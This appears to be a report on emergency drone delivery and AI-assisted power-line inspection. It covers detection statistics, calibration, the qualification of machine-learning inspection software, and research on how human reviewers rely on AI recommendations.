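Drones can deliver defibrillators before an ambulance arrives, but few patients have benefited. In the Swedish service, drones arrived first in 67% of cases, but bystanders connected about 10% of the delivered devices before the ambulance came, and about 3% gave a shock. Cheng and colleagues found one documented survivor. In a Danish city, the median ambulance response (3 minutes 25 seconds) was shorter than the median drone flight (4 minutes 47 seconds). In a Florida case that HealthDay describes, a woman attached the pads to her husband about four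 minutes before the ambulance arrived, but his heart rhythm was one that a shock cannot correct, and he died.

There is even less evidence on outcomes in disaster relief. The Better India's *‘They Had Lost Hope’* reports that a company's drones took food, water and medicines to more than 1,000 people in flooded parts of Assam, India, including some in places that boats could not reach. This figure measures access, not how many people would have become ill or died without the drones.

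### Urgency and the people below

SORA does not account for a flight's benefit, but the argument for accepting more risk in an emergency depends on how large that benefit is. The Rwandan results help to estimate it.

| | Main estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per hospital per month | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries per hospital per month (assumed) | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths prevented per million deliveries | 14,500 | 500 |
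| Bystander deaths per million flight hours (assumed) | 1 | 100 |
| Flight hours per delivery, including return (assumed) | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander deaths per million deliveries | 1 | 100 |

The main estimate adds Jeon and colleagues' results for bleeding and trauma, and assumes that the drones just meet JARUS's target for deaths on the ground. The sceptical estimate leaves out trauma, uses a value near the bottom of the 95% range for bleeding, and assumes the drones are 100 times as dangerous. Under the sceptical estimate, the service still prevents five deaths for each one it causes.

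This supports having a delivery service, at least for hospitals close to a drone port. For distant hospitals, the benefit is uncertain and longer flights put more people at risk. But the calculation does not settle whether a single urgent flight may break a safety limit, because that depends on the benefit gained by taking the extra risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the wind on the way to the clinic is above the drone's tested limit, and the hospital estimates that the drone would lose control once in 10 flight hours instead of once in 1,000. The flight takes 20 minutes, so the chance of a crash is 1 in 30. If one crash in 200 kills somebody on the ground, the risk to bystanders is 1 in 6,000. If flying the blood instead of driving it would cut the patient's risk of dying by 10 percentage points, the expected benefit is about 580 times the risk to bystanders, even after allowing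 for flights that never arrive. If a vehicle could bring the blood only slightly later, and the drone cut the patient's risk by just 0.1 percentage points, the ratio would fall to about six, and for a routine top-up there would be no benefit to justify the risk.

Supporters of letting urgent blood deliveries exceed the usual safety limits can point out that ambulances already endanger other road users by driving through red lights, and that the villagers under the route may need blood one day. Opponents can reply that the villagers did not agree to the risk and gain nothing from the flight. The hospital also estimates the risk itself, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its drone while a patient is bleeding. Once calling a flight "urgent" exempts it from the limits, staff may use the word more often.

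The benefit in the first case is so large that a fixed limit that ignores urgency would probably lead to preventable deaths. But the opponents are right that the hospital should not decide alone, in the middle of an emergency, how much danger the villagers must accept. The aviation authority could set a higher limit in advance for WHO-level emergencies with no comparably fast alternative, and review every flight that used it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per flight, for example, the hospital could not send this drone straight over the houses and would have to find a route on which a crash was less likely to hit anyone. The drone's return is not urgent, so if it can land at the clinic, it should stay there until the wind drops.

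## Measuring whether inspection findings can be trusted

After the drones fly along the damaged line, the electricity company has thousands of pictures and a list of suspected defects from its software. Before it sends the crew to a pole or switches the line back on, it needs to know how often the software misses a defect and how often it reports one that isn't there. Engineers who inspect aircraft and nuclear plants have long measured both, and most of their methods also work for a camera on a drone.

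### Probability of detection

The probability of detection is the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size. Long cracks are easier to see than short ones, so engineers draw it as a curve over defect size. They collect defects of known size, have the system inspect them, and record each result as a hit or a miss. They then fit a curve to the results. For cracks in steel bridges, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges Using Probability of Detection*, used a common form:

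ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(a)

Here p is the probability of detection, a is the crack length in millimetres, and β₀ and β₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. A computer searches for the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the recorded hits and misses most likely. If a candidate curve gives a crack an 80% chance of detection, a hit on that crack counts as 0.8 and a miss as 0.2. The computer multiplies these numbers for all the cracks and keeps the curve with the highest product.

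The best-fitting curve for the bridge software had parameter values of −1.890 and 0.858. On that curve, the software finds a 10 mm crack about half the time and a 50 mm crack about 81% of the time. The detection rate reaches 90% at about 117 mm, the size engineers call a90.

A different set of cracks would have given a slightly different curve, so engineers also calculate a lower limit for the curve at 95% confidence. The crack size at which this lower limit reaches 90% detection is called a90/95. It is always larger than a90, but the gap narrows as more defects are included in the trial. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) gives 60 or more defects as typical for a hit-or-miss study. Many of them should be near the limit of what the system can detect, because cracks that are easy to see reveal little about the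 rest of the curve. The standard reference for these calculations is the US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which offers guidance but sets no requirements.

Some power-line defects, such as a missing retaining pin, have no useful size. For these, the company could instead plot detection against the number of pixels across the pin, which depends on the camera and its distance. Kompanets and colleagues fitted a second formula that includes image resolution. By that formula, with one of the cameras they considered, the chance of detecting a 50 mm crack is 74% from 3 metres and 44% from 10 metres. Keeping the drone further from the conductors protects the line but makes defects harder to detect, so the company should measure detection at the distance its drones will keep.

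### Why 29 out of 29 is enough

Sometimes the buyer cares about only one flaw size, such as the smallest crack that could make a component fail. A handbook on damage-tolerant design, on the website of the crack-growth analysis program AFGROW, says that NASA qualifies its inspection suppliers at a fixed crack size, while the US Air Force prefers the full curve. The usual target, according to ASTM's *Data Points*, is a probability of detection of at least 90%, shown with 95% confidence. Developers of the weld-inspection software in the UK nuclear regulator's trial have the same target.

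A system that finds 29 defects in 29 trials meets this standard. If its true probability of detection were exactly 90%, it would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. A worse system would have a smaller chance. An inadequate system therefore passes less than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. Finding 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052, just above the 0.05 limit. If the system misses one defect, it must find 45 defects in 46 trials.

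Good systems often fail this test. A system that finds 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row, and one that finds 99% fails a quarter of the time. Suppliers therefore have a reason to repeat the test. A system that finds 90% of defects has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the buyer should ask how many attempts the supplier made.

The trials also have to use 29 different defects, because several pictures of one cracked insulator are not independent trials. Xia and colleagues had five inspectors look at X-ray images of 105 simulated weld cracks twice, about a week apart. The researchers estimated how deep a crack had to be for an inspector to notice it. This depth varied by about 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) from crack to crack, by 4 from inspector to inspector, and by only 2 between looks at the same crack by the same inspector. Treating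 all 1,050 observations as independent would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

Passing at one defect size does not guarantee that the system will find larger defects, as ASTM points out in its standard for hit-or-miss trials. On the bridges, the software could classify a very long crack as part of the background. The test also ignores false calls, so software that reported every component on the line as defective would score 29 out of 29.

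Most software gives each suspected defect a score and reports those above a threshold. As with runtime monitors, a supplier can move the threshold to improve either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, but only by making the other worse. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) therefore states that detection figures for two methods are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate.

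### What an alert or a clean report means

Suppose the storm company's software checks 10,000 components, of which 50 are defective. It finds 95% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. The company receives about 47 true findings and 199 false ones, and the software misses 2 or 3 defects. Only about one finding in five is correct, even though both error rates look low, because there are 199 sound components for every defective one.

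The share of correct reports depends heavily on how much damage there is. The table uses the same software throughout.

| | Routine survey | The storm case | A much worse storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective components in 10,000 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| True findings | about 5 | about 47 | 475 |
| False calls | 200 | 199 | 190 |
| Missed defects | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 25 |
| Share of reports that are right | 2% | 19% | 71% |

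An alert therefore justifies a second look at the picture before the company sends a crew. At 15 seconds each, one person could review all 246 reported components in about an hour. If this reviewer rejects 90% of the false calls and accepts 95% of the true findings, the crew gets a list of about 65 components, of which roughly 45 are really defective. The reviewer would also wrongly reject about two real defects. If an alert suggests immediate danger, such as a conductor lying in a garden, the company should keep people away before checking the picture.

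If a component has no alert after the flight, the chance that it is defective falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,900. That is a good reason to visit a single pole last, but the company switches on a whole section of line at once. If the section through the village has 200 components and staff have correctly dismissed every alert there, the chance that at least one defect remains is still about 5%. Over the entire line, the chance that the software missed at least one of the 50 defects is about 92%, assuming the misses are independent.

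The company can therefore use a clean report to decide the order of the crew's visits, but it needs further evidence before switching the line back on beside houses. That evidence needs to come from a check that fails for different reasons, such as an electrical test or a foot patrol, because a second flight with the same camera from the same angle would probably miss the same defects.

### Confidence scores

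Inspection software often attaches a confidence to each finding, such as "cracked insulator, 90%". These figures are useful only if the software is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, the company can collect 100 findings with a stated confidence of about 90% and have someone inspect the components. The software is well calibrated at that level if about 90 are defective, and overconfident if only 60 are. With 100 findings, chance alone could move the result by about six percentage points either way.

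Software can lose its calibration when it moves from the laboratory to the line. Developers often use test sets in which defects are common, because they need enough examples. If half the components in a test set are defective, an alert from the storm software is correct 98% of the time, so a stated confidence of 98% would be accurate for that set. On the storm line, where 1 component in 200 is defective, the same alert is correct 19% of the time.

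The company can correct for the difference if it knows roughly how common defects are on the line. A confidence of 97.9% corresponds to odds of about 47 to 1. The odds that a component was defective were even in the test set but are 1 to 199 on the line. Dividing 47 by 199 gives odds of about 0.24 to 1, or 19%. After a storm, nobody knows the defect rate in advance, so the company should repeat the calculation with several plausible rates.

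An average can also hide poor calibration in bad conditions. If findings with a stated confidence of 90% are right 98% of the time in dry weather and 60% of the time in rain, and a fifth of them come from rainy flights, overall accuracy is still about 90%. Software can be well calibrated without being useful. A program that gave every component on the storm line a 0.5% chance of being defective would be perfectly calibrated but would not help inspectors find a broken insulator.

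Some scores rank findings but are not probabilities. Kompanets and colleagues counted a region as a crack if it scored above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they wanted to miss few cracks and expected people to remove the false calls. A buyer should not read such a score as a probability without a calibration check.

### Why benchmark results are not enough

Developers usually compare image software on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled pictures. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. The storm software is 98% accurate. A program that never reported a defect would score 99.5%, because it would be right about all 9,950 sound components. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when some classes are much rarer than others.

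Another common measure is intersection over union, which compares the box the software draws around a defect with the box a person drew. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. An accurate box matters if the software is supposed to measure a crack, but a badly drawn box can still lead the crew to the right insulator. Cracks are long and thin, so a small shift greatly reduces the overlap, and Kompanets and colleagues therefore accepted an overlap of 20%.

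The asset owner wants to know how many dangerous defects will remain on its own line after the inspection, and how many wasted visits it will cause. Neither measure shows this, because neither relates detection to the size of the defects or their number on the line. Kompanets and colleagues cite a 2020 case study by Wójcik and Żarski in which an algorithm reached about 90% accuracy on pictures of concrete bridges but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

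The choice of test pictures can make software look better than it is. If a developer takes 20 pictures of each pole and divides them at random, pictures of the same pole end up in both the training set and the test set. The software may then do well partly because it was trained on the same poles. A fairer test uses whole power lines that were left out of training, preferably in another district and with a different type of insulator.

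Raindrops on the lens, low sun and wet, dark wood can also change how a defect looks, and the storm company will use the software in these conditions. It should keep the pictures from at least one storm out of training and compare the software's results on them with its results for dry days. Even 5,000 pictures from one storm only show how the software performs in that storm, and the next may bring different conditions, such as snow.

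Small physical changes can matter as much as weather. In the X-ray study by Xia and colleagues, turning a very narrow crack by a few degrees could make its obvious mark disappear from the image. Training cannot help software find a defect that left no trace in the image. An inspection report should therefore list components that the drone photographed badly or not at all, so that nobody mistakes them for sound ones.

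The company could run a blind trial, in which the people and software analysing the pictures don't know where the defects are. It could mount 29 damaged insulators among several hundred sound ones on a disused line and fly the drones past in poor weather. If the software made no false calls on 150 of the sound insulators, the 3/n rule would put its false-call rate below about 2%. Looking for missed defects on the real line would take far longer. Only 2 or 3 of the roughly 9,750 components without alerts are defective, so a random check of 300 would have less than an 8% chance of finding one.

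### Comparisons with human inspectors

Imperfect software may still be better than the people it assists or replaces. The classic evidence about human inspectors comes from the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), for which 49 inspectors from 25 states carried out ten tasks on test bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of each main part of a bridge on a ten-point scale. The researchers predicted from the results that only 68% of such ratings would fall within one point of the average.

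Close inspection for cracks went much worse. Forty-four inspectors examined part of a steel bridge with 174 places where a weld might crack. Seven of these places had marks that looked like cracks, between 5 and 30 mm long. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one of these marks and did so 12 times (3.9%). They made 43 false calls in 7,234 inspections of the other places (0.6%). Only 22% of their reports were right. The figure for the storm software is similar because it makes many false calls, though it finds nearly all the defects.

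The 3.9% detection rate probably understates how well the inspectors did. Dye and magnetic particle tests did not confirm any of the seven marks as cracks, so they were probably not cracks. The study would still record a miss when an inspector looked closely at a mark and correctly dismissed it. However, some inspectors did not look closely. Only 58% used a flashlight, and 56% examined more than three-quarters of the welds in one important group.

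Kompanets and colleagues compared their bridge software with two published curves for human inspectors. Campbell and colleagues (2019) derived one from trials on steel bridges, where inspectors mostly worked at arm's length. The other comes from a recommendation by DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, and rests partly on expert opinion. The table gives the probability of detection calculated from each of the three curves.

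| Crack length | Software | Inspectors (Campbell and colleagues) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The software does better on short cracks, but one of the two human curves does better above about 150 mm. The cracks in Campbell and colleagues' trials were all shorter than that, so their figures for longer cracks are extrapolations. Kompanets and colleagues also simulated how much of the total crack length each inspection would miss. For a varied set of cracks averaging 118 mm, the software missed 9%, compared with 12% and 22% for the two human curves. For cracks averaging 372 mm, it missed 4%, compared with 2% and 9%.

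This comparison probably favours the software. Kompanets and colleagues tested it on 239 pictures from routine inspections, in which inspectors had already found each crack and marked its length on the steel. The set therefore excludes cracks that the inspectors missed, and the software may have learned to associate their marks with cracks. Somebody had also pointed the camera at the damage, which a drone on a first pass cannot do. The software made false calls in 20% of the pictures, but every picture contained a crack, so this figure does not measure how often it would report a crack in undamaged steel.

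Inspectors and software may work best together. In a 2025 case study by Kim, Ruan and colleagues, which Kompanets and colleagues cite, an inspector working alone found 60% of the cracks in a concrete structure, and 90% with help from software. Kompanets and colleagues warn that such case studies are small and generalise poorly. They know of no comparison between software and visual inspectors before theirs that was more than a case study.

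The electricity company cannot use any of these bridge results to judge how well software finds broken insulators. Global Times reported an accuracy of more than 95% for a Chinese insulator robot, but the company cannot fill in the storm table from that figure without also knowing the false-call rate and the number of damaged insulators in the test.

### What the nuclear industry asks of learned software

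Nuclear plants decide whether to trust an inspection through a more formal process, which the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) calls qualification. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the plant operator first states which defects the inspection must find and how well. The inspection company then assembles a technical justification, a written case that draws on physics, computer models, laboratory work and field experience. If this is not enough, inspectors also take part in practical trials on test pieces with deliberate defects.

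An independent qualification body assesses the evidence. This body can be an outside organisation, a separate part of the plant operator's company or a panel formed for one case. Its certificate must state any limits, for example that the method can detect cracks but cannot measure them. ENIQ (2025) explains in separate guidance how the amount of work varies with the importance of the component and the difficulty of the inspection. A simple case may need only a short statement based on existing evidence.

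ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) applies this approach to machine-learning software and remains part of the 2026 methodology. It distinguishes four uses of the software: checking a person's finished analysis, alerting a person who still examines everything, selecting the parts that a person examines, and working alone. ENIQ concludes that all four need qualification, even the first, because people may rely on the software without intending to. The storm company's use is the third kind, since its staff look only at pictures with an alert and nobody checks the others.

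The supplier must freeze the software before qualification so it stops learning. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but nobody may use its results until it has been qualified as a new version. ASTM also limits its guide on assisted defect recognition to software that stays fixed after qualification.

As under AMLAS, the supplier must justify its data and hold some back for the final test. Here the data must represent sound material as well as defects. The supplier is also expected to report suitable performance figures, such as a probability of detection curve, with their uncertainty.

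For conventional methods, ENIQ separates open trials, in which inspectors know about the defects, from blind ones. For learned software, it recommends a single blind trial, to keep the test independent of the software's development. The trial should include the defects that are physically hardest to detect. Defect types that were rare in the training data may also count as hard cases. The trial can also include defects smaller than the target size, to show how much margin the software has. The qualification body may require the software to find every defect at or above the target size.

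ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate after qualification as an early warning. Sound components are far more common than defects, so problems caused by unfamiliar conditions will probably appear first as extra false calls. If the storm software's false-call rate doubled, the company would see about 200 additional alerts after one flight. If its detection rate fell from 95% to 85%, the software would miss five more defects, and nobody would notice until something failed. The warning is incomplete, however, because fog or a dirty lens could hide defects without adding false calls.

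ENIQ expects software to perform as consistently in service as it did during qualification, because software does not get tired or distracted. This is reasonable in a nuclear plant, where engineers know the component and control how the probe moves over it. A drone beside a storm-damaged line takes pictures from changing angles and in varying light, so the electricity company will need to check the software's performance more often than a nuclear operator would.

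ENIQ considers its principles equally suitable for other industries. In shipping and offshore work, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* also covers the validation of such software, and leaves responsibility for the inspection's outcome with people. Full nuclear-style qualification would be excessive for software that only sorts pictures for a maintenance archive, but it is much easier to justify when a report of no defects could help return a line above someone's house to service.

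### Evidence to request before acting on findings

An asset owner should ask the supplier or operator for:

- a list of the defects the software is meant to find, the smallest size that matters for each, and the types it does not cover
- a probability of detection curve with its 95% limit, measured with the same camera and at the same distance as the real inspection, and the number of different defects behind it
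- the false-call rate on sound components, at the same threshold as the detection figures
- the expected numbers of true findings, false calls and misses on the owner's own assets, for both a routine survey and a storm
- the results of a blind trial that somebody other than the supplier ran, on assets and in weather absent from training, including any failed attempts
- a calibration check for each main defect type and weather condition, if the software states its confidence
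- the error rates of the whole process, including human review, and a list of components without a usable picture
- the software version behind all these results, and the tests the supplier will repeat after a change
- records of what crews found at the components they visited, both with and without alerts

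## How people rely on machine recommendations

In the storm case, the software flags 246 components, and a reviewer decides which of them the repair crew will visit. The quality of the crew's list depends on the reviewer's decisions as well as the software's error rates, because the reviewer can accept a wrong result or reject a right one. A remote supervisor answering a drone's request and a hospital coordinator deciding which clinic gets the next delivery can make the same two mistakes.

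People over-rely on a machine when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Their reliance is appropriate when they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take these definitions from a review of 22 experiments. They distinguish reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. A supervisor may distrust a drone's advice and follow it anyway because there is no time to check, so a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether staff would catch an error.

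Counting how often people agree with the software does not show how much they rely on it, because a reviewer who agrees that an insulator is cracked may have reached that conclusion independently. Most researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the recommendation and let them change their answer. The most important cases for safety are those where the person was right at first and the software was wrong.

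### How the errors arise

Only about one in five of the storm software's alerts is right, so the reviewer mostly rejects alerts and may start to do so out of habit. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids*, seven trained testers checked ten images of a component used in X-ray machines and rejected 197 of the software's 214 suggestions. Six of those were defects that testers had classed as critical when working without the software, and the researchers suspect that fatigue led the testers to reject them. But the software also led the testers to three defects they had missed without it.

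Over-reliance is harder to notice in the storm case, because the reviewer accepts every clean result without opening the picture.

A supervisor who is busy with one drone may approve another's landing site after only a glance. Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and take control from a machine that is working adequately. In interviews for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an operator of search-and-rescue robots recalled that the team had lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy and taken control, causing robots to roll over and damage their hardware. Operators who watched the robots complete similar courses on their own learned to rely on them sooner.

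Researchers disagree about how many drones one person can supervise. According to Aerospace America, NASA researchers found that supervisors could focus on only one issue at a time, and concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic. In that simulator study, working pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised 25 to 30 drones in one session and were meant to have 80 to 100 in the air in the next. The pilots' workload stayed mostly normal and did not differ significantly between the sessions.

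This does not debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, although Adams and colleagues, who worked with Wing on the study, write that it does. Their eye-tracking data for the larger fleet come from six pilots, and every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice. Wing's drones also handle most unexpected events themselves, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when many drones need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

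In emergency delivery, a coordinator with one drone and three waiting orders may follow a ranking that omits important information, such as a nurse's remark that a patient is getting worse. The coordinator could also rely too little on the system, ignoring a correct ranking and sending the drone to whoever sounds most alarmed. Staff may also reject good advice because they want to look competent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see whether they relied on them.

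### Whether people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for choices between fixed options, such as "defective" or "sound".

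People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at recognising birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the combination only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

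These averages cover very different tasks, and the results varied widely. The AI systems are also several years old. As software improves, it will probably outperform people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person tended to make the result worse.

Studies with professional inspectors are rarer. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had Siemens factory workers each check 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw the software's quality score, and half also saw a heatmap highlighting the part of the picture that most influenced it. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists each checked 50 X-ray images for lung lesions. The table gives the share of defects or lesions found, and balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for defective and sound cases.

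| | Software alone | People with a score | People with a score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory defects found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Factory balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lung lesions found | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Lung balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Without heatmaps, the factory workers let through more defects than the software alone would have. The radiologists found many lesions that the software missed, but also raised more false alarms. Human review can therefore make an inspection either more or less likely to catch a defect. Neither experiment had a group that worked without software, so neither shows how much the software helped.

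### Ambulance dispatchers

The closest evidence on delivery priorities comes from ambulance services. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, covering 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. Software calculated a risk score for each patient. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, dispatchers were shown which patient had the highest score.

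Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were later found to be the worst, or tied for worst. Dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the recommendation and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The researchers warn that small changes in how they filled in missing data could make the improvement statistically insignificant.

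Dispatchers followed the recommendation 80.9% of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 72.2% of the situations, so on average departing from it made their decisions worse. Some may have had good reasons that vital signs do not capture, but the figures suggest that dispatchers relied on the recommendation too little.

An earlier trial in Copenhagen had a similar result. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did no better than those who did not. Such trials are still scarce. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found only one randomised trial among five studies of dispatch support.

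### Confidence, explanations and time pressure

Telling people how confident the software is seems to help little. In the Swedish trial, a red marker meant high confidence and an orange one low confidence. The software's choice was right 78.5% of the time with a red marker and 67.4% with an orange one, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a study in which 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles. Showing them more of the information behind the software's advice improved their decisions, but showing them its confidence did not. The storm company could make better use of a confidence score by automatically sending uncertain findings to a second reviewer.

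Explanations such as heatmaps have mixed effects on how often people catch software errors. At Siemens, workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the software's wrong results, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of wrong results, slightly fewer than the 57.7% overruled by those without. This may be because a product defect is easy to confirm once a heatmap points to it, while a faint shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous.

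An explanation can also be too persuasive. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with AI experience to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14. One group saw only its verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence.

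| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The chatbot group scored barely above the 70% they would have scored by always agreeing with the software. Participants kept far fewer of their right answers with the chatbot than with the dashboard, but they rated their trust in the two almost equally (4.23 and 4.20), so the trust ratings would not have revealed the problem.

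Asking people to judge first is a common remedy. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they decide, among the methods that have improved reliance. But participants in the drone experiment also answered before they saw the explanations, and many then abandoned correct answers. A first judgement helps more if the company records it and sends disagreements to a third person.

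There is less direct evidence on time pressure. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for 200 pictures and typically spent about five seconds on each, but the researchers did not test a shorter limit. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance* measured workload instead. For each point that people's workload rose above their own usual level, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a problem the automation had missed. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. A reviewer is therefore most likely to miss the software's errors on the night after a storm, when there are the most pictures to check.

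Much of this research studied people who do not do the job in question. Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The findings on heatmaps and dispatch come from professionals, but those on chatbots and on requiring people to make a first judgement mostly do not.

### Whether a human check makes a recommendation safe

Having a person make the final decision can be a weak safeguard against software errors, though a supplier may cite it to answer doubts about its product. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from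 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a chest X-ray study cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

The next table shows how many of 100 wrong recommendations would remain wrong after a human check, at the rates found in these experiments.

| People checking | Errors left out of 100 |
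|---|---|
| Siemens workers with heatmaps | 3 |
| Siemens workers without heatmaps | 14 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays, without heatmaps | 42 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays, with heatmaps | 49 |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80 |

A second check is worth less when the person and the software tend to make the same mistakes. The share of defects that both miss is:

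share the software misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose the storm company has 200 defects in a year. Its software misses 5% of them, or ten, and a reviewer who examines every picture misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%, or two defects. But glare or a bad camera angle can hide a defect from both. If the reviewer misses 80% of the defects that the software misses, the second check catches two of those ten instead of eight. A reviewer who opens only the pictures with alerts catches none of them.

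Human review can also introduce errors. Siemens workers without heatmaps overruled 6.5% of the software's correct results. If reviewers behaved like them when checking software that was wrong about 20 pictures out of 1,000, they would correct about 17 errors but introduce about 64, leaving about 66. Siemens workers with heatmaps overruled only 1.4% of correct results, which would leave about 14 errors. These totals count missed defects and false calls equally.

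A human check works only if the person has enough time to make it. A supervisor who takes ten seconds to open a picture and answer is too slow when a drone is at the edge of a village, because at 15 metres per second the drone covers 150 metres in that time.

Reviewers also need information independent of the software's conclusion, such as the original picture or a view from another angle. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), wrong AI output made people worse at finding defects in video games, but those who also received background knowledge about the task corrected more of the errors. The mammogram results show that skill matters too, and reviewers may lose it if they only check alerts.

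Finally, the person must have the authority to refuse. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces systematic over-reliance partly to badly designed incentives. If the storm company judges its reviewers by how many alerts they clear per hour, it rewards them for not looking closely. If reviewers must explain why they disagree with the software but never why they agree, they will probably agree more often. The supervisor should be able to stop a flight, and the reviewer to keep the line switched off, without asking a manager who is under pressure to restore power.

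### A staged introduction

The company can measure how its own staff behave before it depends on their checks. In the first stage, silent running, the software analyses every flight but the people making decisions do not see its results. The Swedish researchers did the same in their control group. The company can then compare both the staff's decisions and the software's results with what line crews found at the poles. The crews should not know either beforehand, since that could influence what they report.

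In the second stage, advisory use, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's result, and then give a final answer. The company can compare the reviewers alone, the software alone and the two together on the same pictures. It can also plant errors, for example by labelling an insulator known to be broken as undamaged, and count how many the reviewers correct. Somebody must remove the planted cases before the crew receives its list.

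In the third stage, the software gets limited authority over decisions that are easy to reverse. It could set the order of the crew's visits while the line is off, with people still deciding when to switch the line back on. The Swedish results suggest that dividing decisions this way can work. Spangler and colleagues calculated that using the software's choice when its confidence was high, and the dispatchers' choice otherwise, would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as using the software's choice every time.

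The thresholds in the table are invented. The company should set its own before each stage begins, so that enthusiasm or the cost of the software does not influence them later.

| Stage | Condition for moving forward | Condition for stopping or moving back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Over at least three storms and 60 confirmed defects, the software finds as many as the staff and flags no more than 2% of sound components | It repeatedly misses one type of dangerous defect |
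| Advisory use | Staff and software together find more defects than either alone, and reviewers correct at least 27 of 30 planted errors | Reviewers correct fewer than 24 of 30 planted errors |
| Limited authority | The software takes on one further task, after a new silent run for that task | The software puts a dangerous defect near the end of the crew's list, or its false-call rate doubles |

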